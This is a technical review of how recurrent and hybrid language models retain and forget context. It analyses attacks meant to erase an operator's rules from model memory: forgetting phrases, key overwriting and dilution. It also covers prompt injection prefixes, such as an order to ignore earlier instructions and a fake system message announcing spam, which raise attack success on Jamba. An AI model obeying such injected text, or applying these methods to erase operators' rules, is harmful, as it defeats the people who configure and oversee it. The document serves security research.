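In *DASC*, Yu, Sun and colleagues (2026) estimated retention in three open models so that servers could save smaller memory states. They calculated it from the trained weights, using one fixed gate input per model. The half-lives below follow from their medians.

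| Model | Unit with its own retention | Median retention | Half-life (tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Next | head | 0.969 | 22 |
| Kimi K3 | channel | 0.942 | 12 |
| Kimi-Linear | channel | 0.471 | 0.9 |

When Yu and colleagues ran real text through the models, the ranking of units by observed decay largely matched these estimates, with median rank correlations of 0.80 to 0.90. The ranking is therefore more reliable than the half-lives, which depend on the chosen gate input.

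Channels also vary widely around these medians. In 98.3% of Kimi K3's heads, some channels would keep more than a thousandth of a write after 64 tokens and others would not. An implant could disappear from most channels within a sentence but survive in the slow ones. The estimates come from the weights alone, so an attacker can identify an open model's slow channels without running any text through it.

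The gate's starting values also influence what a model learns. *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?* (2026) describes a small layer with per-channel decay and no delta rule. When every channel started with fast decay, the layer tracked order but had no memory, and the reverse was true when every channel started with slow decay. Spreading the starting retentions from about 0.78 to 0.999 (half-lives of about 3 to 693 tokens) solved both problems.

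### Relevance is not trustworthiness

Even a gate that forgets well has learned only what helps to predict text. A simplified case shows what that rewards. Suppose the memory holds a value, and a share $r$ of it remains when a later token reads it. With probability $p$ the later text needs the full value, and otherwise it needs zero. The expected squared error is proportional to

$$p\,(1-r)^2+(1-p)\,r^2$$

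This is smallest when $r=p$, so the best share to keep equals the probability that the content will be needed. Who wrote the content matters only if it changes that probability.

An attacker would therefore imitate text that usually matters later, such as a definition, a name or an instruction to remember something. In Gated DeltaNet, each later token's retention value applies to everything in the head, so it can't remove only the attacker's entry.

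The passkey test already contains such text. The prompt in the version Chen and colleagues used says that important information is hidden in irrelevant text and adds, "Find it and memorize it." A high score on a test like this also means that a planted sentence can survive thousands of tokens. But the final question asks for the passkey by name, whereas an implant has to affect the answer to a question the attacker didn't write.

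The wording of a question can greatly affect whether a model recalls what it has stored. In *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026) replaced the correct answers in documents with different ones and tested models of about 340 million parameters. A model with Kimi Delta Attention gave the replacement answer 14.4% of the time when asked the original question. When the prompt repeated the four words that came before the answer in the document, the rate rose to 60.3%. For a comparable attention model, it rose from 16.4% to 73.8%. So the recurrent model had often stored the replacement answer but needed a matching cue to retrieve it. The experiment involved no attacker, and the models had no training in which sources to trust.

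Training models to recall more could make them worse at forgetting what they should. Lindqvist and Orvieto found that only 1.7% of tokens in a sample of web text completed a rare word pair seen earlier in the same context, so ordinary training may do little to teach exact recall. They improved recall by repeating sentences in the training text and giving more weight to tokens that benefit from long context. Neither change depends on who wrote a sentence, so both would probably help a model remember an attacker's sentences too.

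Advertisements and spam comments are often untrustworthy and irrelevant to what follows, so a forgetting gate that helps the model predict text well should let them fade. Training on examples whose correct answers don't follow planted instructions could also teach a model to store such instructions weakly. A developer could test this by presenting the same sentence once as the user's words and once as part of a web page, then comparing how strongly the model stores each version and how much of it the model retains later.

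Forgetting is often the wrong response to untrusted text. A user who asks for a summary of a web page needs the model to remember what the page says, including any false claims, without obeying its instructions. The model can't separate remembering the text from obeying it with a single retention number for a whole head, so it has to do so when it uses what it has stored.

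## Inputs that make memory drop earlier content

An erasure attack, which makes the memory lose trusted text such as an operator's rule, can work in three ways.

| Route | What the attacker's tokens must do | What happens to older content | Tokens needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Driving retention down | Produce low values at the forgetting gate | Everything in the head shrinks | A few, if such text exists |
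| Overwriting | Bring keys that overlap with the trusted ones | Entries with overlapping keys lose their values | One per known key, or about as many as the keys have dimensions |
| Dilution | Add many new pairs | It stays but drowns in newer content | Hundreds or more |

Attack research has focused on the first route and on Mamba models. Mamba has no delta rule, so an attacker can't overwrite individual keys in it. Evidence on the other two routes comes mainly from tests of ordinary recall.

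### Overwriting the same keys

*Error Correction in Trained TTT Layers* (2026) measures overwriting in an idealised memory with 128-dimensional keys. The test stores an old value and then a new one, each under a noisy copy of the same key, and queries the memory with the clean key. The score is the output's similarity to the new value minus its similarity to the old one. The first and last columns below are calculated from the noise levels.

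| Overlap between the two noisy keys | Measured score, delta rule | Old value's weight relative to the new one |
|---|---|---|
| 1.00 | 0.999 | 0% |
| 0.95 | 0.949 | 5% |
| 0.76 | 0.738 | 24% |
| 0.44 | 0.384 | 56% |
| 0.16 | 0.128 | 84% |

An attacker therefore needs a fairly close match to replace a trusted value using one token. Contradicting an instruction in its own words would probably give a closer match than paraphrasing it. When the memory simply added both values, the score stayed within 0.001 of zero at every noise level, because the old value kept its full weight alongside the new one.

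These scores assume a step size of 1. With a step size of 0.1, a rule stated once and contradicted once has 90% as much weight as the contradiction. If the text states and contradicts the rule five times each, the rule still has 59% as much weight.

The attacker can erase the trusted value without using the trusted key. Suppose the two-dimensional memory again holds the value $(3,1)$ at the trusted key $(1,0)$, with full retention and a writing strength of 1. The attacker's keys are $(0.6,\,0.8)$ and $(0.6,\,-0.8)$, each overlapping with the trusted key by only 0.6. The first token leaves 64% of the trusted value at its key, and the second leaves 18%. A third token that repeats the first key leaves 5%. The attacker's two keys add up to a multiple of the trusted key, so the memory's outputs for them determine its output for the trusted key. *Integral DeltaNet* (2026) uses an example with the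 same structure, in which both Mamba-2 and DeltaNet forget the first of three associations. Once decay or overwriting has removed something, the layer cannot recover it from the memory state.

Similar keys also collide in trained models. *Sparse Delta Memory* (2026) tests a recurrent design with many separate memory slots on 200 key–value pairs. Its accuracy was 3% with long random identifiers as keys and 30% with single letters, with nothing else changed. The test involved no attacker, but an attacker could cause the same collisions by filling a page with near-copies of a trusted identifier.

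### Diluting by volume

Dilution works even if the layer never forgets. Suppose a memory only adds key-value pairs, its 128-dimensional keys point in random directions, and every write has the same strength. Each later write adds a little of its value to the readout for an old key. With full retention, this interference is as large as the old value after 128 writes. At a retention of 0.999 it takes about 114 writes, and at 0.99 about 63, because decay shrinks the old value while the newest writes keep their strength. Real keys are not random and a model has many heads, so these numbers are only a rough guide.

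*Overflow Prevention Enhances Long-Context Recurrent LLMs* shows the effect in Falcon-Mamba-7B. The researchers gave the model between 15 and 160 facts and padded every context to 1,200 tokens to keep the length constant. As the number of facts grew, the model retained only a few of them. Separate models trained for this kind of recall did better with a larger memory state, but none retrieved all 128 facts. An attacker who wants to dilute a memory would therefore pack many facts into the text, and limiting the length of untrusted text is only a partial safeguard.

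The forgetting gate helps when ordinary input overloads memory, as in Yang and colleagues' essay test. *Dissecting Linear Recurrent Models* (2026) finds the same advantage over DeltaNet on synthetic tasks. But the gate also gives an attacker the faster way to erase earlier content.

*A Hippocampus for Linear Attention* (2026) adds a small cache that keeps exact copies of the tokens with the largest delta-rule writes. This could protect a surprising trusted instruction from dilution. But because the cache is small, an attacker might push the instruction out by flooding the input with surprising tokens.

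### How many low-retention tokens a wipe takes

*Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026) studies short phrases that make a model lose what it read before them. The paper describes the effect as overwriting. Mamba's update rule produces it by decaying the old state and then adding a strong new write, since the rule never subtracts an old value at a key.

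They derive how long such a phrase must be. Suppose every token in it has a retention of at most $r$, which is below 1. After $L$ tokens, the old memory $M_0$ has shrunk to at most $r^L\lVert M_0\rVert$. The last token adds a write of size $m$, which has not decayed yet. The new write outweighs everything left of the old memory once $r^L\lVert M_0\rVert<m$, which is certain when

$$L>\frac{\ln(\lVert M_0\rVert/m)}{-\ln r}$$

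| Retention of each token | Old memory 100 times the new write | Old memory 1,000 times the new write |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 7 tokens | 10 tokens |
| 0.9 | 44 tokens | 66 tokens |
| 0.99 | 459 tokens | 688 tokens |

Filling the memory with much more trusted content hardly protects it, because the required input length grows only with the logarithm of the ratio. Retention matters far more. When retention varies between tokens, the product of the retentions again determines how much earlier content remains, so a single token with a retention of 0.009 would be enough for a ratio of 100.

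Every retention in Mamba is below 1, so ordinary text also meets the condition if it is long enough, and the result doesn't show that any short phrase is dangerous. In the slow Mamba-2 heads that Chen and colleagues measured, where a write's half-life is over 1.8 million tokens, ordinary text would need about 12 million tokens to reduce old content a hundredfold. A short attack works only if some phrase drastically lowers retention in heads like these. Mamba-2 uses one retention value per head, so a low value clears the whole head at once, but the attacker has to lower retention in many heads with the same few words.

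Like a shrunken implant, old content may still be readable when a new write outweighs it, because a query for the old content may retrieve little of the new write.

In Mamba, a token that lowers retention also writes more strongly, which gives the attacker an advantage that Gated DeltaNet does not. Mamba computes retention $r$ and writing strength from the same step size, and the write is proportional to $1-r$. Gated DeltaNet has a separate gate for each, so a token can clear the memory and then write very little.

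Le Mercier and colleagues found six-token nonsense strings that left the memory of a Mamba model's first block almost the same whether or not informative text came before them, with a cosine similarity of up to 0.997. Even at that similarity, the two states can differ by a component about 8% as large as the state itself. Overwriting the first block's memory this way often did little harm to the model's answers. The block's input also bypasses it through a skip connection, so later blocks can store the same text in memories that the string hasn't cleared.

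### A test with scientific abstracts

The researchers built RoBench-25 to measure what the model forgets. It contains 120 abstracts of 2025 machine-learning papers, each paired with one true and one false statement. A prompt contains a target abstract, a phrase meant to cause forgetting, up to six other abstracts and then the questions. The researchers wrote seven such stock phrases in plain language, without access to the models' weights. The main comparison is between Mamba-2.8B and Pythia-2.8B, a transformer with the same size, training data and context length.

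The benchmark's skill score is twice the accuracy minus one, with a floor of zero, so guessing scores 0 and perfect answers score 1. Mamba scored 0.242 without a phrase and averaged 0.091 with one, a fall of 62%. Its correct answers fell from 149 out of 240 to about 131. The phrases did cause a loss, but the percentage looks large mostly because Mamba's score was already low without them. Pooled over four prompt set-ups, five of the seven phrases lowered accuracy by a statistically significant 5.0 to 8.1 points from 61.5%, and the other two lowered it by less than 2 points.

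Pythia's baseline was weaker still, with 124 correct answers out of 240. That is almost guessing, so its results can't show that transformers resist these phrases. Le Mercier and colleagues addressed this by adding SmolLM3-3B, a transformer trained to follow instructions, whose accuracy never fell below 99%. This shows that the phrases don't disrupt a capable transformer. But SmolLM3 was trained differently from Mamba, and the task was so easy for it that a moderate loss of information might not have lowered its score. The benchmark still lacks a matched pair of models that both do the task well.

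The effect might also occur without clearing the memory, because some of the phrases tell the model to ignore what came before, and it could follow that instruction while still remembering the abstract. The strongest genuine phrase that an automated search found for Mamba lowered accuracy by 7.5 points. A version with the opposite meaning, which said that the earlier content was safe, still lowered it by 5.4 points, so most of the damage came from the phrase's form rather than from the model following the instruction.

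That leaves open whether Mamba lost the abstract or had trouble retrieving it. In one set-up, the prompt named the target abstract again before the questions and asked the model to remember it. The phrases then caused an average loss of 40% instead of 62%. A reminder can't restore information that is no longer in memory, so some of it had probably survived. This is weak evidence, though, because the difference amounts to only a few correct answers per phrase. A warning placed before the abstract lowered Mamba's score even without an attack.

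The stock phrases affected Mamba-2 differently. Its skill score was 0.117 without a phrase. Three phrases lowered it to between 0.058 and 0.075, but others raised it, one to 0.267. The search also produced phrases tailored to Mamba-2, and 37 of the 95 candidates reduced its score to zero. The researchers conclude that Mamba-2 is vulnerable too.

The size of that effect is hard to judge. Mamba-2 began with 134 correct answers out of 240, 14 more than guessing would give on average, and scores from guessing vary by about 8 from one test to another. The search also selected phrases by their scores on the benchmark, so testing them on new abstracts would show how much of the effect is real. Le Mercier and colleagues also tested two hybrids, Jamba and Nemotron, which resisted most of the stock phrases.

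### Activity in the middle layers

To find a sign of the damage inside Mamba-2.8B, Le Mercier and colleagues measured the size of each block's output at the token right after a phrase and compared it with the benchmark score. In blocks 28 to 37, larger outputs went with lower scores, with correlations between −0.91 and −0.97. They propose that the phrase fills the first block's memory and the middle blocks then amplify the disturbance. This is plausible because earlier research located factual recall in Mamba's middle layers.

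The correlation has a problem that the later version of the paper doesn't address. One phrase makes a common method of extracting answers cut off the first letter of every reply, so a strict scorer marks all 960 replies as wrong. With correct decoding, Mamba's accuracy under this phrase is 59.7%, close to the 61.5% without any phrase. The same fault caused the low scores of 38 of the 146 Mamba candidates in the automated search.

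For block 29, the published output sizes and the scores from the reminder set-up give the reported correlation of −0.97 only if the faulty phrase keeps its score of zero. With the corrected score, the correlation is about −0.10, because this phrase caused the largest output in block 29 but did almost no harm. Without the phrase, the correlation is −0.94, but that uses only seven points. Large outputs in the middle blocks may accompany some of the damage, but they don't reliably measure it. The same group later built a detector, *CLASP* (2026), from more detailed features of the block outputs.

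Correlation also can't show that the larger outputs cause the forgetting. Researchers could test this by attacking the model, then replacing the middle blocks' outputs with those from a run without the attack. If the model then answered correctly, the attack would have caused the errors through these blocks' outputs.

### The memory horizon in SpectralGuard

Bonetto (2026), in *SpectralGuard*, states a similar limit in terms of the spectral radius, written $\rho$. In Mamba this is simply the largest retention among a layer's channels at a given token. The memory horizon $H$ is the number of tokens after which older content has become negligible compared with what newer input can build up:

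$$H\le\frac{\ln\!\bigl(\kappa\lVert h_0\rVert/(\varepsilon\sqrt{\lambda})\bigr)}{\ln(1/\rho)}$$

Here $h_0$ is the old state, $\lambda$ measures how much newer input can accumulate, and $\varepsilon$ is the smallest ratio of old to new that still counts as remembered. The constant $\kappa$ is 1 when the channels decay separately, as they do in Mamba. Le Mercier and colleagues compare old content with one new write, while Bonetto compares it with the most that new writes can accumulate. Both find that the horizon shrinks quickly as retention falls; going from 0.99 to 0.98 halves it.

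Bonetto then used the model's gradients to find inputs that lower the spectral radius of Mamba-130M. The average radius fell from 0.98 to 0.32, and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 19.8%. The memory horizon Bonetto calculated shrank from 1.17 million tokens to 45, but observed memory was already under 1,000 tokens before the attack. Bonetto explains that the calculated horizon is an upper bound, and that actual memory falls short of it because retention varies from token to token and newer input interferes with older content.

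The gap more likely comes from a mistake in the calculation. With $\kappa=3$ and $\varepsilon=10^{-5}$, the values Bonetto uses, and an old state about as large as the accumulated input, the formula gives roughly 600 tokens at a radius of 0.98, which fits the observed memory. To get 1.17 million, the logarithm in the numerator would have to be about 23,600. At a radius of 0.32, the formula gives about 11 tokens instead of 45. The bound is useful, but it doesn't support the claim that a million-token memory collapsed.

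The accuracy figures also need confirmation. Bonetto reports similar falls on three other tasks, including from 61.3% to 18.7% on grade-school maths problems and from 48% to 12% on programming. A base model with 130 million parameters would normally solve almost none of these problems, so the reported scores, especially those before the attack, are hard to explain.

Bonetto tried to show that the radius causes the loss by leaving the weights alone and scaling down retention wherever a layer's radius exceeded a chosen limit. With a limit of 0.99, accuracy fell from 100% to zero when the limit applied to all layers, and to 2% when it applied to one. Lower limits, down to 0.5, gave much the same result. In an earlier experiment without intervention, recall had been above 80% whenever the radius was at least 0.95. Bonetto replies that forcing a limit on every token differs from having a radius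 that is naturally that low. That may be true, but the intervention destroyed performance at every limit tested, so it can't show where the critical radius lies, and it may have broken the model in some other way.

Bonetto tested models with up to 2.8 billion parameters on word-shuffled prompts, which changed the average radius by less than 0.001. The tests therefore didn't reproduce the collapse, and they provide little evidence about larger models.

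An attack can also erase memory without lowering the radius. The radius is the largest retention in any channel, so an attack can clear most channels and leave the radius high by sparing one. In Gated DeltaNet, the radius does not reflect overwriting at all. The delta rule reduces memory along the current key, but every orthogonal direction still has retention $r$, so the radius is $r$ whatever the writing strength. If $r = 1$, an attacker could overwrite a complete set of keys and erase all earlier content while the radius stayed at 1. Bonetto acknowledges that attacks that preserve the radius are possible in principle.

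### Corrupting early and late tokens

Attacks near the end of a text have an advantage even without special phrases. *Understanding and Mitigating Bottlenecks of State Space Models* (Wang, Cai and colleagues, 2025) proves that an input's influence on a later output of a Mamba-like layer falls at least exponentially with the distance between them, at a rate set by the largest retention factor.

The researchers tested the consequences on small images from the CIFAR-10 dataset. Each model read an image as a sequence of 1,024 pixels, then classified it from a token after the last pixel. They replaced some pixels at the start or end of the sequence with random noise. The table gives the relative loss of accuracy.

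| Model | Accuracy without noise | First 32 pixels | Last 32 pixels | First 96 pixels | Last 96 pixels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | 67.4% | 2% | 81% | 4% | 85% |
| RWKV | 47.4% | 2% | 68% | 3% | 71% |
| H3 | 65.4% | 0% | 13% | 1% | 27% |
| Transformer | 58.0% | 23% | 8% | 36% | 26% |

With noise in the last 32 pixels, Mamba's accuracy was 12.6%, compared with 10% for guessing among the ten classes. A second test replaced a quarter or nearly half of an image with pixels from an image of another class, to make the model choose that class. This worked far more often in the recurrent models when the replaced pixels were at the end of the sequence than at the start, while their position made little difference in the transformer.

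Gradual forgetting alone does not explain the near-total loss in Mamba, because H3 also favours recent input but lost only 13%. H3's decay rates are fixed after training, while Mamba computes them from each token, so the noise may have disturbed Mamba's gates as well as its stored content. But nobody logged the gates, and the models differ in other ways. The noise may just as well have diluted the image by writing a few large values to memory.

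*Exploring Adversarial Robustness of Deep State Space Models* (Qi, Luo and colleagues, 2024) gives a theoretical bound on errors when a model's parameters are fixed, but allows errors to grow without limit when the parameters depend on the input. Yet on CIFAR-10, small optimised changes to the whole image reduced both the input-dependent model Mamba and the fixed-parameter model S4 to below 1% accuracy by the end of ordinary training. After one kind of adversarial training, both classified about 36% of the altered images correctly. These attacks aim to cause a wrong answer, so they don't show whether the memory lost earlier input.

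Wang, Cai and colleagues infer that recurrent language models are especially vulnerable to instructions appended after a system prompt, and that fine-tuning may not fix this. But a model has more opportunity to preserve early content in text than in their image test. Their theorem sets only an upper limit on influence, and that limit is very loose when the largest retention is close to 1. In the slow Mamba-2 heads described earlier, a system prompt would hardly fade unless later text lowered the gate.

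They also fixed one channel's retention at 1, which raised a two-layer Mamba's average recall of stored pairs from 72% to 84%. No input can lower that channel's retention, so the change would block the first route to erasure there. New writes can still dilute what the channel stores, and the researchers didn't test the change under attack.

### Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention and Titans

None of these experiments used Gated DeltaNet, Kimi Delta Attention or Titans, so their measurements are harder to apply to those models than the algebra is. No newer published test seems to have tried an erasure attack on these models.

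The bound on phrase length also holds for Gated DeltaNet, because its erase step can only shrink the memory further overall. At the median retention that Yu and colleagues estimated for Qwen3-Next, a hundredfold reduction takes about 150 tokens of ordinary text. A head with that retention has already lost most of what came before the last few paragraphs, so an attacker has little to erase there. A distant system prompt survives mainly in the heads that forget slowly, so an attack that works by lowering retention has to affect those heads.

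Making the memory drop earlier content is harder in Kimi Delta Attention because each channel has its own decay factor. An input has to lower the factor for every slow channel in a head, rather than a single factor for the whole head. Training may have linked the channels so that their factors tend to fall together, which researchers could check in the released models. The bound doesn't automatically hold for Gated DeltaNet-2, because its erase step can increase the magnitude of old content.

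Unlike Mamba, models with the delta rule can also lose earlier content when new input with similar keys overwrites it. The RoBench-25 results are therefore an incomplete guide to these models, even if their gates turn out to be harder to manipulate. A stock phrase about forgetting probably has keys unlike those of a scientific abstract, so it would overwrite little of the abstract. Text that restates the abstract's claims with different values would overwrite more, but the benchmark includes no such text.

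In Titans, the momentum buffer slows a wipe because it keeps restoring recent entries. With a retention of 0.5, a momentum factor of 0.9 and no later corrections, a trusted surprise that has just entered the buffer takes about 50 tokens to fall below one hundredth of its first write. An entry that left the buffer long ago takes 7 tokens to shrink by the same factor. An operator's rule placed right before the untrusted text would therefore outlast one at the start of a long context. To clear both quickly, the attacker also has to lower the momentum factor. These figures come from the update equations for a matrix memory. In a deeper memory, what a query returns may change by more or less than the weights do.

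It is still unknown how low real text can push the gates, and whether the first route works depends on this. Anyone with an open Qwen or Kimi model could measure it by running a large set of web pages through the model and recording, for each slow head or channel, the lowest product of retentions over any 50 tokens. If no page brings that product below about 0.5, a short wipe is unlikely to happen by accident, although optimised text might still cause one.

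Tests of how these inputs affect behaviour should cover instructions as well as facts. Afendulev and colleagues found that the recurrent state of hybrid models carries instructions better than exact details, so a benchmark of true-or-false questions might not detect the loss of an operator's rule.

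## What changes when the model also has attention layers

The erasure experiments described so far mostly used models without attention, but the largest open models with these memory layers are hybrids. In *Translating KV Caches Between Hybrid-Attention Language Models*, Kvedaras and Rasymas (2026) count 69 Gated DeltaNet layers and 23 attention layers in Qwen3.8, a 2.4-trillion-parameter model that Alibaba released in August 2026. Qwen3.5 has the same three-to-one ratio.

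An attention layer stores a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$ for every token and doesn't rewrite them afterwards. For a query $q$ with $d$ dimensions, it returns a weighted average of the values:

$$o=\sum_i\frac{e^{\,q\cdot k_i/\sqrt d}}{\sum_j e^{\,q\cdot k_j/\sqrt d}}\;v_i$$

In the threat model, the trusted text comes first, so its attention entries already exist when the attacker's span begins. A phrase that empties the recurrent state leaves them intact. Diluting them is also much harder. If the trusted entry's exponent is 12 higher than every other entry's, it keeps 94% of the attention weight when there are 10,000 other tokens and 62% when there are 100,000. In the idealised recurrent memory from the previous section, 128 further writes produced as much interference as signal.

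Attention can't directly edit an implant in a recurrent layer's state. It reads its own entries and adds the result to the current token's vector. Later recurrent layers may write some of the retrieved text into their own memories, and the delta rule then corrects an implant whose key overlaps with that write. Qwen3.5's first three layers are Gated DeltaNet layers with no attention below them, so retrieved text can reach them only if the model generates it as output and then processes it as input. *Suppressing Pressure, Amplifying Evidence* (2026) edits the write gates of Gated DeltaNet layers because changing attention scores doesn't directly control what they store.

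### When attention misses the trusted text

Some hybrids limit how far back attention can read. *Some Attention is All You Need for Retrieval* (Michalak and Abreu, 2025) studies RecurrentGemma, whose attention layers cover only the last 2,048 tokens. An attacker who controls a longer stretch of input could push the operator's rule out of that window and then erase it from the state.

Other attention layers keep every entry but read only some of them. In Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, each query reads at most 2,051 tokens, which a small scoring component picks. Kvedaras and Rasymas found that the selected tokens nearly always included the passage with the answer, but their texts were harmless. An attacker could try to fill the selection with text that scores higher than that passage.

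Fine-tuning can also weaken long-range attention. Zhou, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Attention Amnesia in Hybrid LLMs*, fine-tuned hybrids on worked mathematical solutions. Afterward, HypeNet-9B's score on one retrieval test with 256,000 tokens fell from 67.2% to 9.4%. Putting back the attention layers' original query and key matrices restored long-range retrieval without further training. These hybrids were converted from existing transformers, so models trained as hybrids from the start, such as Qwen and Kimi, may lose less of their long-range retrieval.

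### Facts from attention, behaviour from the state

In the experiment described earlier, Afendulev and colleagues tested nine hybrids, keeping either the recurrent state or the attention entries from a context. The lookup task was to return one value from a small dictionary. The table gives the share of correct responses on that task and on following a language instruction for five of the models.

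| Model | Lookup, state only | Lookup, attention only | Language, state only | Language, attention only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 0% | 89% | 70% | 1% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 0% | 99% | 83% | 8% |
| Kimi-Linear-48B | 0% | 94% | 77% | 0% |
| Jamba2-3B | 0% | 77% | 55% | 7% |
| Falcon-H1-34B | 0% | 85% | 41% | 25% |

The split is weakest in the larger Falcon models, which run attention and Mamba side by side in each block. When the context described a persona, the 34-billion-parameter Falcon kept to it more often with attention alone (33%) than with the state alone (18%).

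Resetting a channel puts a model in a state that didn't occur in training, which could cause some of these failures. To avoid this, Afendulev and colleagues ran a second experiment in which a model read two contexts with different dictionaries and language instructions. They then combined the attention entries from the first context with the recurrent state from the second. Qwen3.5-4B always answered with the value from the first context in the language requested in the second. Kimi-Linear did so at least 98% of the time and the largest Falcon 71–72% of the time.

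Reporting an instruction was separate from following it. With attention entries alone, Qwen3.5-9B named the requested language in English 90% of the time and in that language itself 5% of the time. With the state alone, the figures were 10% and 95%. The probe used only 20 languages, and the smallest Falcon did not show the reversal. Still, an operator who checks for erasure by asking the model to repeat its rules could get a correct answer from a model that has stopped following them.

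Attention can also prevent factual errors that the model makes with only its state. After reading a list of words such as "bed", "pillow" and "dream", Qwen3.5-4B with only its state wrongly said that an associated but absent word was in the list 87% of the time, compared with 10% for unrelated absent words. With both attention and the state working, it never made this mistake. An implant that only makes a false claim seem familiar would therefore have little effect whenever the model can use attention to look up the answer.

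Language and persona are broad settings, but an operator's rule often contains exact content, such as a list of customers whose records the model may open. Following such a rule probably requires both channels, and these experiments didn't test that case.

### The state helps choose what attention retrieves

Michalak and Abreu switched off the attention heads in Jamba-Mini-1.6 and two RecurrentGemma models, and retrieval fell to zero. Repeating the context and the question didn't help. Jamba's average on GLUE, a set of basic language tasks, fell by only 6.6 points. They concluded that recurrent layers contribute nothing to retrieval, but the experiment shows only that attention is necessary, and the recurrent layers could be necessary too.

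Zeng, Feng and Chen (2026), in *Who Asks, Who Answers*, tested that directly. Their prompts contained eight pairs such as "mango=wood", followed by a question about one key. They ran Qwen3.5-9B on two prompts with the same pairs but different questions, stopping one token before the end. Then they copied the state of three adjacent Gated DeltaNet layers from the first run into the second, and let the second run process its own last token. In 99% of cases, the model answered the first prompt's question. Copying the state of the three-layer group just below, or of the lowest such group, had no effect.

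The three layers sit directly below the attention layer where the answer first appears, and they mainly affect that layer's query. When the researchers recomputed the attention scores with a query from a run without these layers, the right entry received much less attention and ranked first only about half the time. Using keys from such a run instead made little difference.

Removing the group's output altogether left accuracy at 100%. The next attention layer's weight on the right entry dropped from 83% to 6%, but later attention layers recovered the answer. Replacing the group's state, by contrast, made the model follow the wrong signal almost every time. For an attacker, planting a wrong target in a hybrid's state is therefore more promising than erasing the right one.

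Larger models spread the job over more layers. In Qwen3.5-27B, replacing the output of any single group did not redirect the answer, but replacing the output of five groups together redirected it in 98% of cases. Removing all five left accuracy at 100%. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, which activates only 3 billion of its parameters per token, was more fragile, and removing three groups cut its accuracy to 34%. An attack is still possible when several groups are involved, because an attacker's text passes through every layer, but the same text would have to corrupt the output of all those groups.

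The copied state already included the question, which is the main obstacle to applying this result to an attack. A real attacker's span ends before the question arrives, so the implant would have to survive the question's writes or change how the layers process the question. Zeng and colleagues show what a wrong state can do, but whether any text can produce such a state is still open.

A result from Kvedaras and Rasymas seems to conflict with the clean split between facts and behaviour. They move conversations between hybrid models by converting the attention entries and copying or rebuilding the recurrent state. When they emptied either the attention entries or the recurrent state after the move, the receiving model found none of the hidden items. Afendulev and colleagues, by contrast, got good lookup from attention alone. The results probably differ because Kvedaras and Rasymas transfer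 the question along with the context, so emptying the state also removes the question. Afendulev and colleagues had the model read the question afterwards, so the recurrent layers could build the query.

Ordinary measures of prediction quality may not reveal this kind of damage. In a transfer to Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a version with an empty state found 13% of the hidden items, while a version with a converted state found 86%. Yet their average divergence from the model's normal predictions was similar, at 0.078 for the empty state and 0.063 for the converted one.

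### What an implant could steer

In a hybrid, an implant in the state is a poor way to supply a fact, because the model would look up a false price or a fake account number in the attention entries for the attacker's text. The state could influence the language, tone or role in which the model answers, and perhaps which passage attention retrieves. An attacker might put the false fact in plain text and use the implant to increase the attention weight on it. This combination is an inference from separate experiments, none of which attempted it.

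The transfers between Qwen models give a small example of behaviour transferring with the state. Qwen3.5 begins 32% of its answers on one test with a space, and Qwen3.8 never does. After receiving a copy of Qwen3.5's state, Qwen3.8 did so 28% of the time. Applying a correction to the state removed this behaviour. In the other direction, Qwen3.5 refused 6 of 100 harmless requests for an access code after receiving Qwen3.8's corrected state. By itself, Qwen3.5 refuses none of these requests and Qwen3.8 refuses 2. The plain copy didn't produce the refusals, so simple inheritance doesn't fully explain them. Kvedaras and Rasymas caution that the evidence is two markers in one pair of models.

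Direct edits to a state give only rough control. Wang and Reid (2026), in *Residual Streams Read, Recurrent States Remember*, changed the representation of a concept inside several Mamba models and a Nemotron hybrid. Editing the recurrent state alone could make a model name a different country, but the edits worked less reliably on tasks that required reasoning from the new concept. For example, after an edit replaced Brazil with Mexico, a question about the country's language should have produced "Spanish", but the models often produced the new concept itself, "Mexico". An attacker who can only supply text has even less control over what the state holds.

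### Jamba and Nemotron under the stock phrases

Le Mercier and colleagues tested their forgetting phrases on two hybrid models. One, Jamba-1.7-Mini, has 52 billion parameters, and one in eight of its layers uses attention. It scored 1.000 on the abstract test without a phrase and at least 0.992 with one. These scores are consistent with recovery of the lost information through attention, but the test may have been too easy to reveal a moderate loss, as with SmolLM3.

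*CLASP*, the same group's follow-up, describes Jamba as collapsing on retrieval. An optimised string containing the end-of-text marker caused the collapse; the stock phrases never did. The same string also brought Pythia, which has no recurrent state, down to zero, though Pythia had started close to zero. Three instruction-tuned transformers resisted it. An end-of-text marker can disrupt attention too, so this result isn't good evidence of damage to the recurrent state.

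Nemotron-3-Nano has 23 Mamba-2 layers and 6 attention layers. It scored 0.892 without a phrase. It scored between 0.900 and 1.000 with six of the seven phrases, and 0.958 with the end-of-text marker. The seventh phrase, a fake system message that announced spam and ordered the model to ignore everything above, cut the score to 0.683.

This phrase has the decoding fault described earlier, but that fault would have given Nemotron a score of zero, so it probably doesn't explain the drop. A more likely reason is that Nemotron is trained to follow instructions, and the message instructs it to disregard the abstract it needs. Testing a message in the same format with an instruction to keep the information would help distinguish following the instruction from forgetting. Le Mercier and colleagues ran that control on Mamba but report none for Nemotron.

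### Injected instructions after a disturbing phrase

The more worrying result for hybrids concerns prompt injection, in which text from an untrusted source contains an instruction that the model carries out. Le Mercier and colleagues put different kinds of text before an injected instruction and measured the attack's success on a scale from 0 to 1, averaged over tasks from three datasets.

| Text before the injected instruction | Jamba | Llama 8B | Llama 70B |
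|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.490 | 0.403 | 0.272 |
| Escape characters, such as line breaks | 0.565 | 0.467 | 0.388 |
| An order to ignore earlier instructions | 0.612 | 0.498 | 0.142 |
| A fake answer to the original task | 0.713 | 0.380 | 0.398 |
| All of these combined | 0.743 | 0.510 | 0.165 |
| Combined, relative to none | 1.516 | 1.265 | 0.607 |

Both Llama models are pure transformers. Le Mercier and colleagues treat the combined text as similar to their forgetting phrases and read the last row as evidence that damage to Jamba's state makes injections more effective.

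The explanation is plausible. If a phrase weakened the recurrent state but not the attention entries, Jamba should still retrieve facts but follow its original instructions less reliably. The two tests show this pattern, with retrieval intact and injections succeeding more often. Afendulev and colleagues' results also indicate that Jamba2-3B, a smaller related model, stores the language instruction mainly in its recurrent state.

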